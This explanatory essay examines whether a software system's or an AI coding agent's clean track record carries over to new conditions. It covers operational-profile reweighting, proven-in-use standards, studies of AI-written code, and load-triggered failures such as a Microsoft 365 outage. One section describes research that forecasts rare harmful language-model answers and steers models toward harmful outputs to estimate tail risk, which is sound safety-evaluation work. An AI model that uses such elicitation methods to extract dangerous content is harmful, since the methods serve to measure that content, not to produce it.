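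This invented story shows why a company can't always check the changes one at a time. The assessor accepted the chip on good evidence, and the heat was within the sensor's specification. But the old record depended on the plants shutting down whenever they got that hot, and nobody had listed this as a condition. Because the story is invented, it can't show how often this kind of problem occurs.

### Counting how often the code runs

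All of these calculations use no information about the service's internal workings. Bishop (2002), in *Rescaling Reliability Bounds for a New Operational Profile*, improves on them by counting how often each part of the program runs.

Bishop starts with a single fault that causes a failure with probability λ on each run. The chance that it stays hidden for T runs and then causes a failure on the next is λ(1 − λ)^T. A fault with a large λ would probably have appeared already, and one with a tiny λ is unlikely to cause a failure next time. The most dangerous fault lies in between, at λ = 1/(T + 1), and even its chance is below 1/(eT), where e is about 2.718. For a program with N faults, the bound is N/(eT). If the billing service has ten faults left after 60,000 invoices, the chance that the next invoice is wrong is at most about 1 in 16,000. The company would have to estimate the number of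 faults some other way. Bishop also assumes that people fix each fault as soon as it causes a failure.

Now the mix changes. Suppose part j of the program has L(j) lines out of a total of L, and used to run q(j) times per invoice but now runs q′(j) times. If faults are equally likely in every line, and each causes failures in proportion to how often its part of the program runs, then the bound is multiplied by:

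S = Σ [L(j)/L] × [q′(j)/q(j)]

Bishop's smallest example is a program with three parts of ten lines each, one that always runs and two branches, of which each run takes one. If 99% of runs took the first branch while the record was being built, and the split then becomes even, the bound rises by a factor of about 17. If the billing service had the same structure, with one branch for home currency and one for foreign, its bound would rise by a factor of about 10. This is less than the factor of 30 above because Bishop averages over all the places a fault might be, whereas the earlier calculation assumed that any errors would affect only foreign invoices.

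If the split had been even during the record, the bound would not have risen, however the mix changed later. Bishop calls this a "fair" test profile, in which each branch runs in proportion to the amount of code it leads to. He doubts that anyone could achieve it exactly in a real program, because of loops, shared subroutines and decisions that depend on one another. But the idea suggests that a record can match expected use too closely. A company that tests its service only on the invoices it expects learns very little about the code that handles everything else.

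Bishop checked the theory on two human-written programs with known faults. The first came from an experiment on reactor protection, and he ran it 10,000 times on each of several mixes of random inputs. When the test inputs clustered around middling values and the later inputs around the extremes, the predicted factor was 346. When the test inputs were spread evenly, the factor for the same later inputs was only 1.2. The second program, from the European Space Agency, gave factors of 3.8 and 1.1 for two mixes. For the changes of mix he plotted, the failure rates calculated from the known faults stayed within the rescaled bounds. Two programs are a small sample, and Bishop describes the theory's assumptions as debatable.

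His method even gives a figure for code that has never run. Suppose 1% of the billing service's lines handle something new, that this will apply to 60% of invoices, and that the program contains ten faults. Those lines then contain 0.1 faults on average. If a fault there makes every one of those invoices wrong, the expected error rate from the new code is at most 6%. This is much better than "anything up to 60%", but it comes from the assumptions about the faults, not from the record.

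But a new case does not always run new code. The service would probably round a yen invoice with the same lines it uses for euros. Those lines would run as often as before, so the multiplier would stay near 1 while every yen invoice was wrong. On Ariane 5, too, the conversion ran as it always had but received a larger number. Bishop concedes that this part of his theory is "open to challenge", since the values passing through a piece of code can become more dangerous without the code running more often. His counts are good at finding neglected parts of a program, but the yen defect and the Ariane fault were both in parts that had run many times.

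### Partial credit for old evidence

After a change, people often either keep the whole record or throw it away. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, look for a middle option. They consider a driverless car that has driven through winter in one city and will now drive there, unmodified, in summer. Only the mix of weather, light and traffic changes.

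The paper uses conservative Bayesian inference, the method described earlier that assumes the least favourable prior. In its example, the assessor is 80% confident that the car fails in at most 1 in 10,000 scenarios in each season, and 90% confident that summer is no worse than winter. The paper supports the second belief with the share of difficult scenarios, which falls from 14% in winter to 9% in summer. The assessor wants to know how confident to be that the car fails in at most 1 in 1,000 scenarios in summer.

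After 200 summer scenarios without a failure, the paper gives a confidence of 84.4%. Adding 1,000 clean winter scenarios raises it to about 89.9%. In this example, 1,000 winter scenarios replace about 120 summer ones, so each is worth roughly an eighth of a summer scenario. More winter driving helps less and less, because it cannot remove the doubt about whether summer is worse.

The paper omits the proof of its theorem, and its figures look too high for the assumptions it states. Without any winter driving, the formula for conservative Bayesian inference given earlier yields 82.7%, not the paper's 84.4%. With the 1,000 winter scenarios, at least one prior that meets all the stated conditions yields 84.7%, not the paper's 89.9%. That prior includes a 10% belief that the car fails every time in winter but hardly ever in summer, which is absurd, but the conditions allow it. The idea of partial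 credit still holds, but the eight-to-one exchange rate is too unreliable to use.

The 90% belief matters more than the exact figures because it connects the winter record to summer. It would be hard for the billing company to defend, because the expansion sends far more invoices through the least tested part of the service, whereas the share of difficult scenarios falls in the car example. The company could make a better case if it stopped selling abroad, but it would also need to know in advance which cases are difficult. Ariane's engineers were wrongly confident that horizontal speed was not one of them. The method also does not yet cover changes to the software itself, which Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues leave for future work, so the company cannot claim this kind of credit if a coding agent rewrites the service during the expansion.

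### What “proven in use” requires

Safety engineers have formal rules for reusing a record. According to the 61508 Association's *Proven-in-Use Policy* (2023), these rules usually come up when someone wants to put a familiar instrument that nobody has assessed under IEC 61508 into a safety system. The standard allows this only if the instrument is "proven in use".

People make such claims about safety-critical systems. Loebl (2013), in *Proposed rewrite of IEC 61508 "proven in use" assessment conditions for SW*, recalls working for the American nuclear regulator on a proposal to use existing software in new power reactors. The companies behind the proposal argued that the software was suitable because it had run for four or five decades without failing.

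The rules mostly limit change. *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (2020) explains that the compiled software and the processor chip must be identical, and that the record must be long, for example a year or more under IEC 61508. The paper criticizes this because it prevents engineers from improving a trained model by retraining it. The rule would be just as awkward for a company whose coding agent updates the billing service every week, because no version would be in use long enough to build a year's record.

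The surroundings matter as well. Omron, a maker of industrial controls, says in *Can an E/E/PE safety-related system contain hardware and/or software* that a claim under IEC 61508 needs analysis and testing if the earlier conditions of use differ in any way from the new ones. But Ladkin found that, for software, the standard's 2010 edition required only "sufficiently similar" use. In his sensor example, an assessor could have approved the new plant on that basis.

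ISO 26262, the corresponding standard for cars, accepts evidence from other vehicle models and even from other industries. According to *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018), the rate of incidents must be below a limit that depends on how dangerous a failure would be, from 1,000 per billion hours for the lowest safety level to 1 per billion for the highest. By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below even the lowest level's limit would take three million hours without an incident. The worked example in the ISO (2012) guideline includes a "change analysis" before the target rates. The 2018 edition of the standard (ISO, 2018) still contains the "proven in use" argument.

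These rules can penalise the more careful supplier. Later in Ladkin's story, the sensor company fixes its software, analyses it thoroughly and collects another half a million clean hours. A customer then needs a sensor that fails less than once in a million hours, which would take three million clean hours to show. The company admits it cannot show this yet. The customer goes to a competitor that logs less but has followed the recommended development methods, and an assessor accepts the competitor's sensor.

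Ladkin and Littlewood's requirement that conditions be "identical" is too strict for any business, since orders in December will never exactly match those in June. Requiring them to be "sufficiently similar" leaves nearly everything to the assessor's judgment. The reweighting calculation suggests a more precise test. If there are no new types of case and no type's share has grown by more than half, the bound is at most one and a half times as high. Ladkin and Littlewood are right about the maintenance mode because the share of an input that was absent from the record has grown by an infinite factor, however rare the input still is.

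Graydon (2013), in *Qualifying SW as “proven in use”*, objects more fundamentally that the whole approach relies on analogy: a system worked in one situation, another situation is like it, so the system will work there too. The argument depends on what "like" means. If engineers knew which conditions the system needs, they could check for them directly and would not need the analogy. Graydon doubts that anyone knows those conditions for most software. He reports that some philosophers consider all arguments by analogy fallacious, though he calls them only "inherently weak".

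The objection is strongest against a company that just says its new market is much like the old one. A company that divides its invoices into types and reweights them has said what it means by "like", and other people can check its figures. But it still relies on the analogy, because it assumes every invoice of a type is equally likely to go wrong. That is a reasonable assumption for next month's euro invoices, since the service has already handled plenty of them. Before the company could assume the same about yen invoices, somebody would have to find out how the code rounds.

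## Does an AI's good record as a builder carry over to its next piece of work?

Suppose the company asks its coding agent to find out how the service rounds yen, and to fix it if necessary. To judge the new code, the company has to rely on the agent's record. Perhaps the agent has made 60 changes to the company's other programs in the past six months, and nobody has found a fault in any of them. By the rule of three, up to 1 in 20 of its changes could still be faulty. This bound is much weaker than the 1 in 20,000 for invoices because the company orders far fewer changes than it sends invoices. The record is also a poor guide to how the agent handles currencies if most of the changes were of other types, such as adding a box to a form or a new discount code.

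### How much the task matters

Veracode, a company that sells code-scanning tools, has measured how much results can differ between tasks. For its *Spring 2026 GenAI Code Security Update* (2026), its researchers gave AI models 80 short tasks in four programming languages. In each task, the model had to complete a function from a comment describing what it should do. The researchers did not tell the models to consider security. Each function could be written safely, but the task made it easy to introduce one of four well-known flaws, which Veracode's own scanner then looked for.

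| Flaw | What can go wrong | Tasks done safely |
|---|---|---|
| Insecure cryptography | The program protects data with a method that attackers can break | 86% |
| SQL injection | A visitor types a database command into a form, and the database runs it | 82% |
| Cross-site scripting | A visitor types a script into a form, and it runs in other people's browsers | 15% |
| Log injection | A visitor adds false entries to the program's log | 13% |

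An agent's average therefore depends heavily on what people ask it to do. If SQL injection were the danger in nine out of ten of its tasks and cross-site scripting in the tenth, it would do 75% of them safely at Veracode's rates. If the company then started building web pages that display what customers have typed, and the proportions reversed, the same agent's figure would fall to 22% because, as with the invoices, the mix of tasks had changed. Pass rates also differ by programming language, at 62% for Python and 29% for Java.

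The exact figures may not be reliable. Veracode benefits if people think AI-written code needs scanning, and any false alarm from its scanner counts as a failure by the model. The figures are also inconsistent. Each flaw had the same number of tasks, so the four pass rates should average to the overall rate, but they average 49% and Veracode reports 55%, perhaps because the figures cover different sets of models. But a six-point discrepancy cannot explain the gap of nearly seventy points between SQL injection and cross-site scripting.

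Veracode's overall rate of 45% comes from tasks chosen because they offer an opportunity to make a particular mistake, and most code offers no such opportunity. IT Brew's *What to do about troubles with AI-generated code* misreads the rate as a finding that 45% of AI-generated code contains vulnerabilities. Veracode also tested single functions that nobody reviewed, whereas a company's coding agent can run tests and revise its work.

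### What people find in real projects

In *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026) studied code that people had kept. They collected 302,579 commits from 6,299 public projects on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. Each commit carried an explicit mark of one of five AI assistants, such as the assistant's name in the author field. They ran standard scanning programs on the files before and after each commit and counted the problems that appeared on the changed lines.

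About 9% of the commits added at least one problem, with rates ranging from 7.5% for GitHub Copilot to 14.8% for Gemini. Most of the problems were "code smells", untidy code that makes later work harder but may never cause a failure. Only 1,650 commits, or about 1 in 180, added an error that could make the program fail, such as using a variable that doesn't exist. In one case, Copilot replaced a number with a named constant but never defined the constant, and a maintainer added the definition three weeks later.

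The 91% of commits without a detected problem and Willison's nine in ten measure different things, so one doesn't confirm the other. Willison meant code that does what he asked for, which a scanner can't check. The billing service's assumption about two decimal places, for example, would probably have passed all of these checks. Two of the researchers also reviewed a sample of the reported problems by hand and found that about 14% were false alarms.

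Nine in ten commits added no problems, but the rest added 17 or 18 each on average. So after 60 clean changes, the company shouldn't assume that the first bad one will contain a single small mistake. It also shouldn't assume that someone will fix the problems later, because about 23% of them were still in the latest version of the project. The share was almost the same for problems more than nine months old, which suggests that people tend to fix such problems early or leave them alone.

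Liu and colleagues did not compare AI-written code with human code because they could not be sure which unmarked commits were free of AI. Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories*. They searched GitHub for comments such as "generated by ChatGPT" and matched the code those comments described with code of similar size from the same project, written before the project's first known use of AI. They obtained nearly 37,000 AI-written functions and other small units with human counterparts, as well as about 7,500 whole files.

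AI-written and human code were very similar in structure. A security scanner raised 10.0 alerts per thousand lines of AI-written code and 13.6 per thousand lines of human code, but the rate of high-risk alerts was about the same. The comparison again depended on the programming language. For example, AI-written code had more high-risk alerts than human code in C and JavaScript but fewer in Python and Java.

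Mao and colleagues' Java result and Veracode's finding that Java was the models' worst language could both be right if people also write a lot of unsafe Java. Veracode compared Java with other languages, while Mao and colleagues compared AI-written Java with human Java. Veracode suspects that the models learned unsafe patterns from old human code. A company that distrusts its agent's Java would not necessarily get safer Java from its engineers.

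Mao and colleagues also tracked the code after it was added. In the first week, AI-involved code needed about as much further work as human code. Over 30 and 90 days it needed more, mostly because a small share of it needed repeated changes. The comparison may be unfair, since the human code came from periods when the project had stopped growing quickly and perhaps needed less attention anyway. Much of the AI-written code also came from ChatGPT, so the findings may not apply well to today's coding agents. Still, the company would be wise to wait before counting last week's changes as part of a clean record.

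### When agents build on their own code

Most of this evidence treats each piece of work separately. But the billing company will ask its agent to change the same service again and again, so a choice the agent makes today can cause trouble next year.

*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 36 problems, which the agent works through in a total of 196 stages. In one problem, the agent writes a program that searches Python code, then has to add other programming languages and later more complicated kinds of search. If the agent assumed throughout the first version that all code is Python, it must then rewrite much of the program, as the billing agent would with its two-decimal assumption. The agent sees the new requirements and its own earlier code, but not the tests used to judge the result.

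None of the 15 models completed a single problem. The best, GPT-5.5, passed every test at 29 of the 196 stages, or 14.8%. This standard is strict because each stage repeats all the earlier tests, so one early mistake can make every later stage fail. On the new tests alone, GPT-5.5 passed 28% of the stages, and on only the main functions described in the requirements, it passed 67%. Across the models, the pass rate on those main functions fell from 65% at the first stage to 36% at the last. Some of this fall may be because the later stages were harder in themselves.

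No human programmers attempted the problems, so the results don't show that people would have done better. But Orlanski and colleagues did compare the agents' code with 473 human-written projects. The share of repetitive or redundant lines was 2.3 times as large in the agents' code, and the share of complexity concentrated in complicated functions was twice as large. That concentration rose over time in 77% of the agents' attempts and 53% of the human projects. The measure of repetitive or redundant lines may be biased against the agents, because it uses 137 rules that the researchers based partly on wasteful habits they had seen in agents' code.

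*SlopCodeBench* has the agent write a program from scratch, but companies often ask agents to change an existing one. *SWE-CI* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on this kind of work with 100 tasks from human-written projects. Each task starts from an old version of a project, and the goal is to make the code pass the tests of a later version, which is 233 days newer on average. One agent studies the failed tests and writes up to five requirements, a second agent changes the code, and they repeat this for up to 20 rounds.

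Most of the 20 models broke something that had worked before in more than three quarters of the tasks. Only two, both versions of Claude Opus, avoided this in more than half. But the instructions forbade the agents to run the tests themselves. In practice, an agent would normally run them and could fix much of what it broke before anyone else saw it, so these figures probably understate how well agents do.

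Neither benchmark shows whether the trouble comes from the agents' code or from the difficulty of the next task. In *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the two. They took 1,377 programming tasks, removed the contents of the functions each task involved, and had an agent rewrite them. They kept the new version only if it passed the same tests as the human original. The agent then attempted the original task twice, once starting from the human code and once from its own.

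In 12 of the 16 combinations of model and benchmark, the agent solved fewer tasks when it started from its own code than when it started from human code, by up to 13 percentage points. The average loss was about 4 points for fixing bugs and 8 for reorganising code. When only one of the two attempts succeeded, it was the one built on human code 64% of the time. The usual measures of complexity explained little of the difference. The best predictors of failure were small differences in how the code checked its inputs and handled errors.

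Part of the gap may arise because the human code comes from public projects, which the models may have seen in training, and because the people who wrote the later tests were working with that code. But the experiment still points to a weakness in a builder's record. Both versions passed the same tests, so a record based on those tests would count both as sound, even though one made the next job harder.

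### When the vendor replaces the model

The model may change even if the tasks stay the same. Willison was worried about the replacement of Claude 4.6 with 4.7, and *SlopCodeBench* includes the Opus versions of both. Opus 4.6 passed every test at 19 stages and Opus 4.7 at 16, which is too small a difference to matter. They tied when only the new tests were counted. But the 19 successes came from 10 of the problems and the 16 from 13, so there were at least three problems where the new model succeeded at some stage and the old one never did. The old model must also have passed some stages that the new one failed. Two runs of the same model can differ too, so chance may explain some of this. After such a replacement, a company's agent could get worse at the work the company cares about while its average score stayed the same.

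A newer model is more likely to do better than its predecessor than worse. In *SWE-CI*, newer models always scored higher than older ones from the same vendor, and the gains were largest for models released in 2026. Discarding the old model's record would be too cautious, since its successor will probably be at least as good at most things.

Security is an exception so far. Veracode's average score was 55% in the spring, and its *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* (2026) gives 56% for the summer. GPT-5.5 did best of the eleven new models, with 68%, but six of them scored between 50% and 53%. Veracode (2026) also found that models built for coding were no safer than general ones. A firm that saw its agent improve at everything else could easily assume that the agent's code had become more secure too.

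Replacing the model often also keeps the record short. At 10 changes a month, the company needs six months to collect its 60 clean changes. If the vendor releases a new model every three months, the company will have at most 30 from each, which leaves an upper bound of about 1 in 10. To claim anything stronger, it has to assume that the new model is no worse than the old one at the work it needs. It could assume this with some confidence for ordinary features, but Veracode's results give it no reason to expect progress on a weakness like cross-site scripting.

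### One mistake in many systems

Suppose the agent has written 20 services for the company, and each has a 2% chance of containing the two-decimal assumption. If the mistakes are independent, there is a 33% chance that at least one service has the fault, but practically no chance that all of them do. If the agent always makes the same choice, there is a 2% chance that all 20 have the fault, and otherwise none do. The expected number of faulty services is 0.4 in both cases, but in the second the company could lose every service on the same day, including any meant as backups.

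Shared mistakes also make the builder's record less informative. If the agent always rounds in the same way, twenty services that handle yen correctly are closer to one piece of evidence about it than to twenty independent ones. But shared mistakes are easier to trace, because an engineer who finds the fault in one service knows to look for it in the other nineteen.

Lovable is a platform on which people build apps by describing them to an AI. According to TechTarget's *Vibe slop in coding*, a researcher disclosed a flaw in 2025 that had left the databases of more than 170 Lovable apps open to people who hadn't logged in. The owners of those apps had no connection with one another except the platform. If each owner had trusted their own app because the others seemed to work, they would all have been wrong, because the apps shared the same flaw.

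Using several vendors may help less than hoped. Liu and colleagues found that code smells were by far the most common problem with all five assistants, although the assistants wouldn't necessarily make the same mistake on the same task. Veracode's *Is AI-Generated Code Secure?* (2026) provides stronger evidence, reporting that the models failed 85% of the cross-site scripting tasks in the summer tests. If two models each fail 85% of the same tasks, their failures must overlap on at least 70% of the tasks.

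People repeat their mistakes too, often by copying code. Mao and colleagues found that about 27% of the lines in human-written files also appeared in other files, compared with 13% for AI-written files. But software can easily find copied lines. An agent that misunderstands currencies may write the mistake differently each time, so searching for the faulty lines would miss the other cases.

### Has AI-written code caused outages?

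Many executives think an AI's good record carries over to its next piece of work. *AI code causes real world production outages* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports on a survey of 300 senior engineering leaders at large British and American companies, held in July and August 2026. In it, 81% said their organisation had suffered an incident or outage linked to AI coding tools in the past six months. In a separate CloudBees survey, cited by TechTarget, 81% of technology leaders had seen more problems in live software tied to AI-generated code, yet 92% felt confident about releasing it. Help Net Security's *Senior engineers are spending their week cleaning up AI-generated code* reports on a New Relic survey of American technology leaders, who rated AI-written code above their own engineers' work, although a large majority had seen it cause at least one failure in six months.

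All three sponsors sell products that the results make more attractive. Undo, which ran the first survey, makes debugging tools, New Relic sells software that monitors running systems, and CloudBees sells tools for testing and releasing code. The bigger problem is that the surveys mostly ask whether anything went wrong, not how often. If a company makes 1,000 AI-written changes in six months and each has a 1 in 600 chance of causing an incident, it has an 81% chance of at least one. The 81% in the first survey is therefore consistent with more than 99.8% of changes causing no incident. Human-written changes cause incidents too, and a firm that lets AI write most of its code will find AI involved in most of its failures.

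New Relic says that AI-generated code introduces nearly twice as many critical problems in running software as human code that a colleague has reviewed. But most of the teams in the survey often released AI-written code without checking it line by line, so the difference may come as much from the lack of review as from the use of AI.

AI's role in the most prominent case, a series of outages at Amazon's online shop in early 2026, is disputed. The Financial Times saw an internal briefing note that listed the use of generative AI among the "contributing factors". According to TechTarget, Business Insider reported from internal documents that AI-assisted code changes had contributed to two outages in one week of March. Amazon lost 120,000 orders in one and an estimated 6.3 million in the other. But an Amazon spokesperson told IT Brew that only one of the incidents was related to AI and that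 none involved AI-generated code.

These accounts may conflict less than they seem to. An engineer who followed bad advice from an AI model could cause an outage that was "related to AI" without using any AI-written code. The accounts still disagree about whether AI played a part in one outage or more. Amazon knows more about its systems than any reporter does, but it has a reputation to protect. Until the company publishes a full technical account, the outages are poor evidence either that AI-written code is dangerous or that Amazon has it under control.

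Outages may be the wrong thing to count for a billing service. TechTarget describes a change at a company called Pearl that would have cut the number of leads it sent to some experts from five a day to two, although a contract guaranteed five. An AI reviewer commented on smaller matters, such as names in the code, and approved the change because nobody had told it about the contract. Neither a mistake like this nor a missing delivery charge would crash anything, so neither would appear in a count of outages.

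### Work the agent has done before

A builder's good record is most useful for routine work. *AI builds, We Analyze* (2026) examined agents' changes to build files, which tell a computer how to assemble a program from its parts. Most of the changes were simple, such as replacing one version number with another, and gave the agent little opportunity to do harm. Even so, 66 files gained code smells, while 31 lost some. Copilot added 226 smells across 266 files and Cursor added 60 across 155, so one assistant's good record does not automatically apply to another.

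The billing company could sort its 60 changes the same way as its invoices. Perhaps 45 were small additions to forms and reports, and two involved currencies. If it asks for another small addition, the 45 clean ones give an upper bound of about 1 in 15 on the failure rate. The true rate is probably lower, because many other firms give the same model the same sort of job, and people would soon notice if it often failed. For currencies, the company has two successes. The rule of three is too rough for two cases, but the exact calculation gives an upper bound of 78%, and even that assumes that rounding yen is no harder than the agent's two earlier currency changes.

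## What happens when the volume grows?

The second of the company's three changes is growth from 10,000 invoices a month to 1,000,000. Suppose the mix of orders stays the same, so the record needs no reweighting, and nobody changes the code. If each invoice is still as likely to be wrong as before, there will be a hundred times as many errors. The heavier load can also cause errors that no invoice would have caused on its own.

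### The same failure rate, a hundred times as often

The clean record of 60,000 invoices is consistent with an error rate of up to 1 in 20,000. That rate would produce an average of one wrong invoice every two months at the old volume and 50 a month at the new one. If customers report only one error in ten, the true rate could be as high as 1 in 2,000, which would produce 500 wrong invoices a month at the new volume.

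A clean month also becomes much less likely. The formula for another clean period, t/(t + s), works for invoices as well as hours. It gives the service a 6% chance of processing its first million invoices without an error. Under the less pessimistic assumption mentioned earlier, the chance is 24%.

More errors may not matter much if each costs about the same to correct and each invoice brings in about the same revenue, because errors then take the same share of revenue as before. But a clerk who could easily fit in one correction every two months may not have time for 50 a month. Growth also matters when a single failure could do serious damage. If one invoice in a million charges a customer a thousand times the right amount, the company could expect this about once in eight years at the old volume, and might reasonably ignore it. At the new volume, it could expect one such invoice every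 month.

Growth builds a record faster. The service will issue its next 60,000 invoices in less than two days, and a month without any errors would lower the upper bound on the error rate to about 1 in 350,000. However, the company collects this evidence by sending invoices to real customers. If customers take three weeks to complain, it will have sent 700,000 invoices before the first complaint arrives, and at an error rate of 1 in 20,000, 35 of them would be wrong.

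### Forecasting rare failures from a small test

The rule of three puts an upper limit on the error rate, but the company still can't tell whether the true rate is close to that limit or close to zero. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), most of whom work at Anthropic, tried to learn more from a small test. They asked whether a model that behaves well on 1,000 test questions will also behave well when people ask it 100,000. They studied language models that answer people's questions, not software that such models have written.

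A language model chooses its words partly at random, so it might refuse a dangerous question 999 times and answer it the next time. Jones and colleagues call the chance that a given question produces the unwanted behaviour its *elicitation probability*. A model may refuse two questions in a test even though one has an elicitation probability of 1 in 1,000 and the other 1 in a billion. The first refusal is a near miss, which is useful information that a simple count of failures leaves out.

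The method then looks at how the worst question gets worse as the number of questions grows. If p is the elicitation probability of the worst question in n, the forecast has the form:

−log p = C × n^(−k)

The researchers estimate the constants C and k from the ten most dangerous questions in the test. They convert each p into a score, −log(−log p), and fit a straight line relating the scores to the logarithm of n. The line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with extremes such as floods and records. For many kinds of random quantity, the highest values follow such a line once the sample is large enough.

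Suppose the worst question in 100 has a 1 in 100 million chance of success, and the worst in 1,000 has a 1 in a million chance. The number of zeros has fallen from eight to six, or by a quarter. The method assumes that it will fall by another quarter each time the number of questions grows tenfold:

| Questions asked | Chance that the worst one succeeds | |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 100 million | measured |
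| 1,000 | 1 in 1 million | measured |
| 10,000 | 1 in 32,000 | forecast |
| 100,000 | 1 in 2,400 | forecast |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 340 | forecast |

To test the method, the researchers had a model write questions asking how to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 of the questions to forecast the worst among 10,000 to 90,000 others. When they forecast from 900 questions to 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value, compared with 72% across all the combinations.

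The average error was larger, at 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If that average covers the same forecasts, the 28% that missed by more than a factor of ten must have missed by a factor of at least 3,000 on average. Many of these probabilities were tiny, so even a huge relative error could make little practical difference. In a safety test, it is better for a forecast to be too high than too low. These forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores.

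Jones and colleagues also forecast the chance of at least one harmful answer across all the questions. This chance can be high even if each question is unlikely to produce one. If each of a million questions has a 1 in a million chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one is 63%.

The experiments extrapolated by a factor of up to about 1,000. The researchers expect the method to work for billions of questions, but they did not check this because it would have cost too much. They drew the test questions and the later ones from the same source, so the results don't show how well the method works under a distribution shift. Most of the experiments measured the chance that a model would produce one fixed harmful sentence. A computer can calculate that chance quickly, but a model could give the same dangerous information in many other wordings.

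*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) addresses this last problem by steering a model towards harmful answers so that they appear more often, then correcting for the steering. If steering makes an answer 1,000 times as likely, that answer counts for a thousandth as much. This reduces the computation needed to estimate the chance of any harmful answer. That estimate could then go into a forecast like the one above. Dorman and colleagues (2026) estimate the chance of rare outputs with a different sampling technique, but their experiments concern how readable a small model's stories are.

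The billing company couldn't apply the method directly, because ordinary code usually handles the same order the same way every time. Each order therefore has a failure probability of either zero or one, and a test contains no near misses. The company could instead record something that varies by degree, such as how long each invoice takes. If the slowest invoice in 1,000 takes two seconds, the slowest in 10,000 takes three, and the service times out after five, the company should expect a timeout at around a million invoices, provided the pattern continues.

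### When the load causes the failure

So far, each invoice has had the same chance of being wrong at any volume. Now suppose the service numbers its invoices by reading the last number used, adding one and saving the result. This works when orders arrive one at a time, but if two arrive within a millisecond of each other, the service reads the same last number for both and gives two customers the same invoice number.

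If N orders arrive at random times over T seconds, and w is the length of the dangerous interval, the expected number of such collisions is about:

N² × w / T

At 10,000 orders a month, the service would produce a duplicate about once every two years, so it would have a 79% chance of getting through its first six months without one. At 1,000,000 orders a month, it would produce about 390 duplicates a month. Increasing the volume by a factor of 100 increases the number of duplicates by a factor of 10,000.

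The error rate per invoice has therefore risen from about 1 in 260,000 to 1 in 2,600, far above the upper limit of 1 in 20,000 that seemed to follow from the record. The rule of three assumes that each invoice is an independent trial, but here whether an invoice is correct depends on what else the service is doing at the time. For this kind of fault, volume is part of the operational profile, even if every order looks the same as before.

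### The Microsoft 365 outage

On 12 November 2026, most users of Exchange Online, Microsoft's email service for organisations, lost access to their mailboxes. The disruption lasted from 16:20 UTC until 16:10 the next day, according to 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026* (2026). Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026) traces it to a latent Windows defect on the gateway servers, which receive customers' connections and pass them on to Exchange Online. El Cronista (2026) reports that Microsoft ruled out a cyberattack and the use of AI tools as causes. The outage shows how load can trigger a hidden fault, but it isn't evidence about AI-written code.

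The defect was in a fix that Microsoft began installing on these servers in July. The fix was rolled out over several weeks and ran worldwide for more than three months without visible harm. The problem was how the servers used a lock, which lets only one task at a time use a shared part of a program. When too many tasks wait for the same lock, a server can use up its processing power and memory on the queue and stop responding.

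IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Issues 'Code Red' After Historic Outlook and Teams Outage* describes what happened next. At 01:07 UTC on 12 November, a routing problem in the eastern United States interrupted connections to Teams, Microsoft's service for chat and meetings. Teams automatically switched to a backup gateway, the one that Exchange Online uses. Nearly 14% of that gateway's capacity was out of service because Microsoft was installing a new version of its software. (Charles Lamanna, a Microsoft executive, had earlier blamed an unrelated problem from the previous day, but the final report attributes the gap to planned maintenance.)

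The gateway ran like this for 15 hours. Then North American traffic reached its daily peak, and servers began to fail. Microsoft considers this combination of conditions within normal limits and says it would have caused no disruption without the defect.

#### Why redirecting traffic spread the failure

When a server stops responding, Microsoft's traffic system sends its users to other servers. Business Standard's *Over 80% of servers were down at peak of global outage* quotes Lamanna as saying that this happens often and normally keeps the service running. It works well when the cause of the failure, such as a broken part, affects only that server. In this outage, every server had the same defect, and each failure increased the load on the rest.

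With 14% of the servers missing, the others each carry about 16% more traffic. With half missing, each carries twice as much, and with 80% missing, five times as much. After the first servers failed from overload, redirecting their traffic made the others more likely to fail too. In less than two hours, more than 80% of the gateway's servers had stopped responding. Lamanna's account gives this figure for the whole gateway, but El Cronista gives it for North America only.

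Microsoft divides the gateway into thousands of units, grouped by region, so that a failure in one region should not spread to others. But a separate fault stopped this isolation from working, according to Mynavi News' *Microsoft 365障害、ゲートウェイの80%以上が応答不能に 世界規模に拡大した原因とは* (2026). The isolation may have seemed reliable for years because few earlier failures had tested it.

#### Why load tests and rollback did not help

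Microsoft had tested the software under heavy load, but the tests used different traffic patterns from those in real use and concentrated on older, weaker machines. A program that copes on a weak machine will usually cope on a strong one. But Lamanna explained in ITPro's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026) that the July defect got worse on newer machines with more processor cores. More cores let a machine run more tasks at once, so more tasks can end up waiting for the same lock.

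Engineers often deal with a bad update by rolling it back to the previous version, but Microsoft's usual tools could not do this quickly for a change several months old. The engineers also had to find the cause first. It took them until 19:20 UTC, three hours into the outage, to establish that the problem was missing servers, not a surge in traffic.

They then wrote an update that restored the old code. They had to take each server out of service, restart it, install the update, restart it again and return it to use. Restarting alone did not help, because the backlog of requests overwhelmed the servers as soon as they came back. Teams recovered earlier because, unlike Exchange Online, it could move to the other gateway.

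#### What three quiet months were worth

This defect depended on how busy the whole gateway was, so the daily peak is a better unit for estimating the failure rate than the single connection. The gateway must have handled an enormous number of connections between July and November, and treating each one as a separate trial would give an extremely low upper bound. Three months contain only about 65 working days. By the rule of three, 65 daily peaks without an outage are still consistent with a failure rate of up to 1 in 22 peaks. Even this bound is too optimistic, because few of those peaks, if any, can have combined the Teams traffic with so many missing servers.

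The same correction applies to the billing service. If it is busiest at the end of each month, its 60,000 invoices include only six peaks. With no failures in those six, the upper bound on the chance of a failure in the next is 39%, even if that peak is no busier than the earlier ones.

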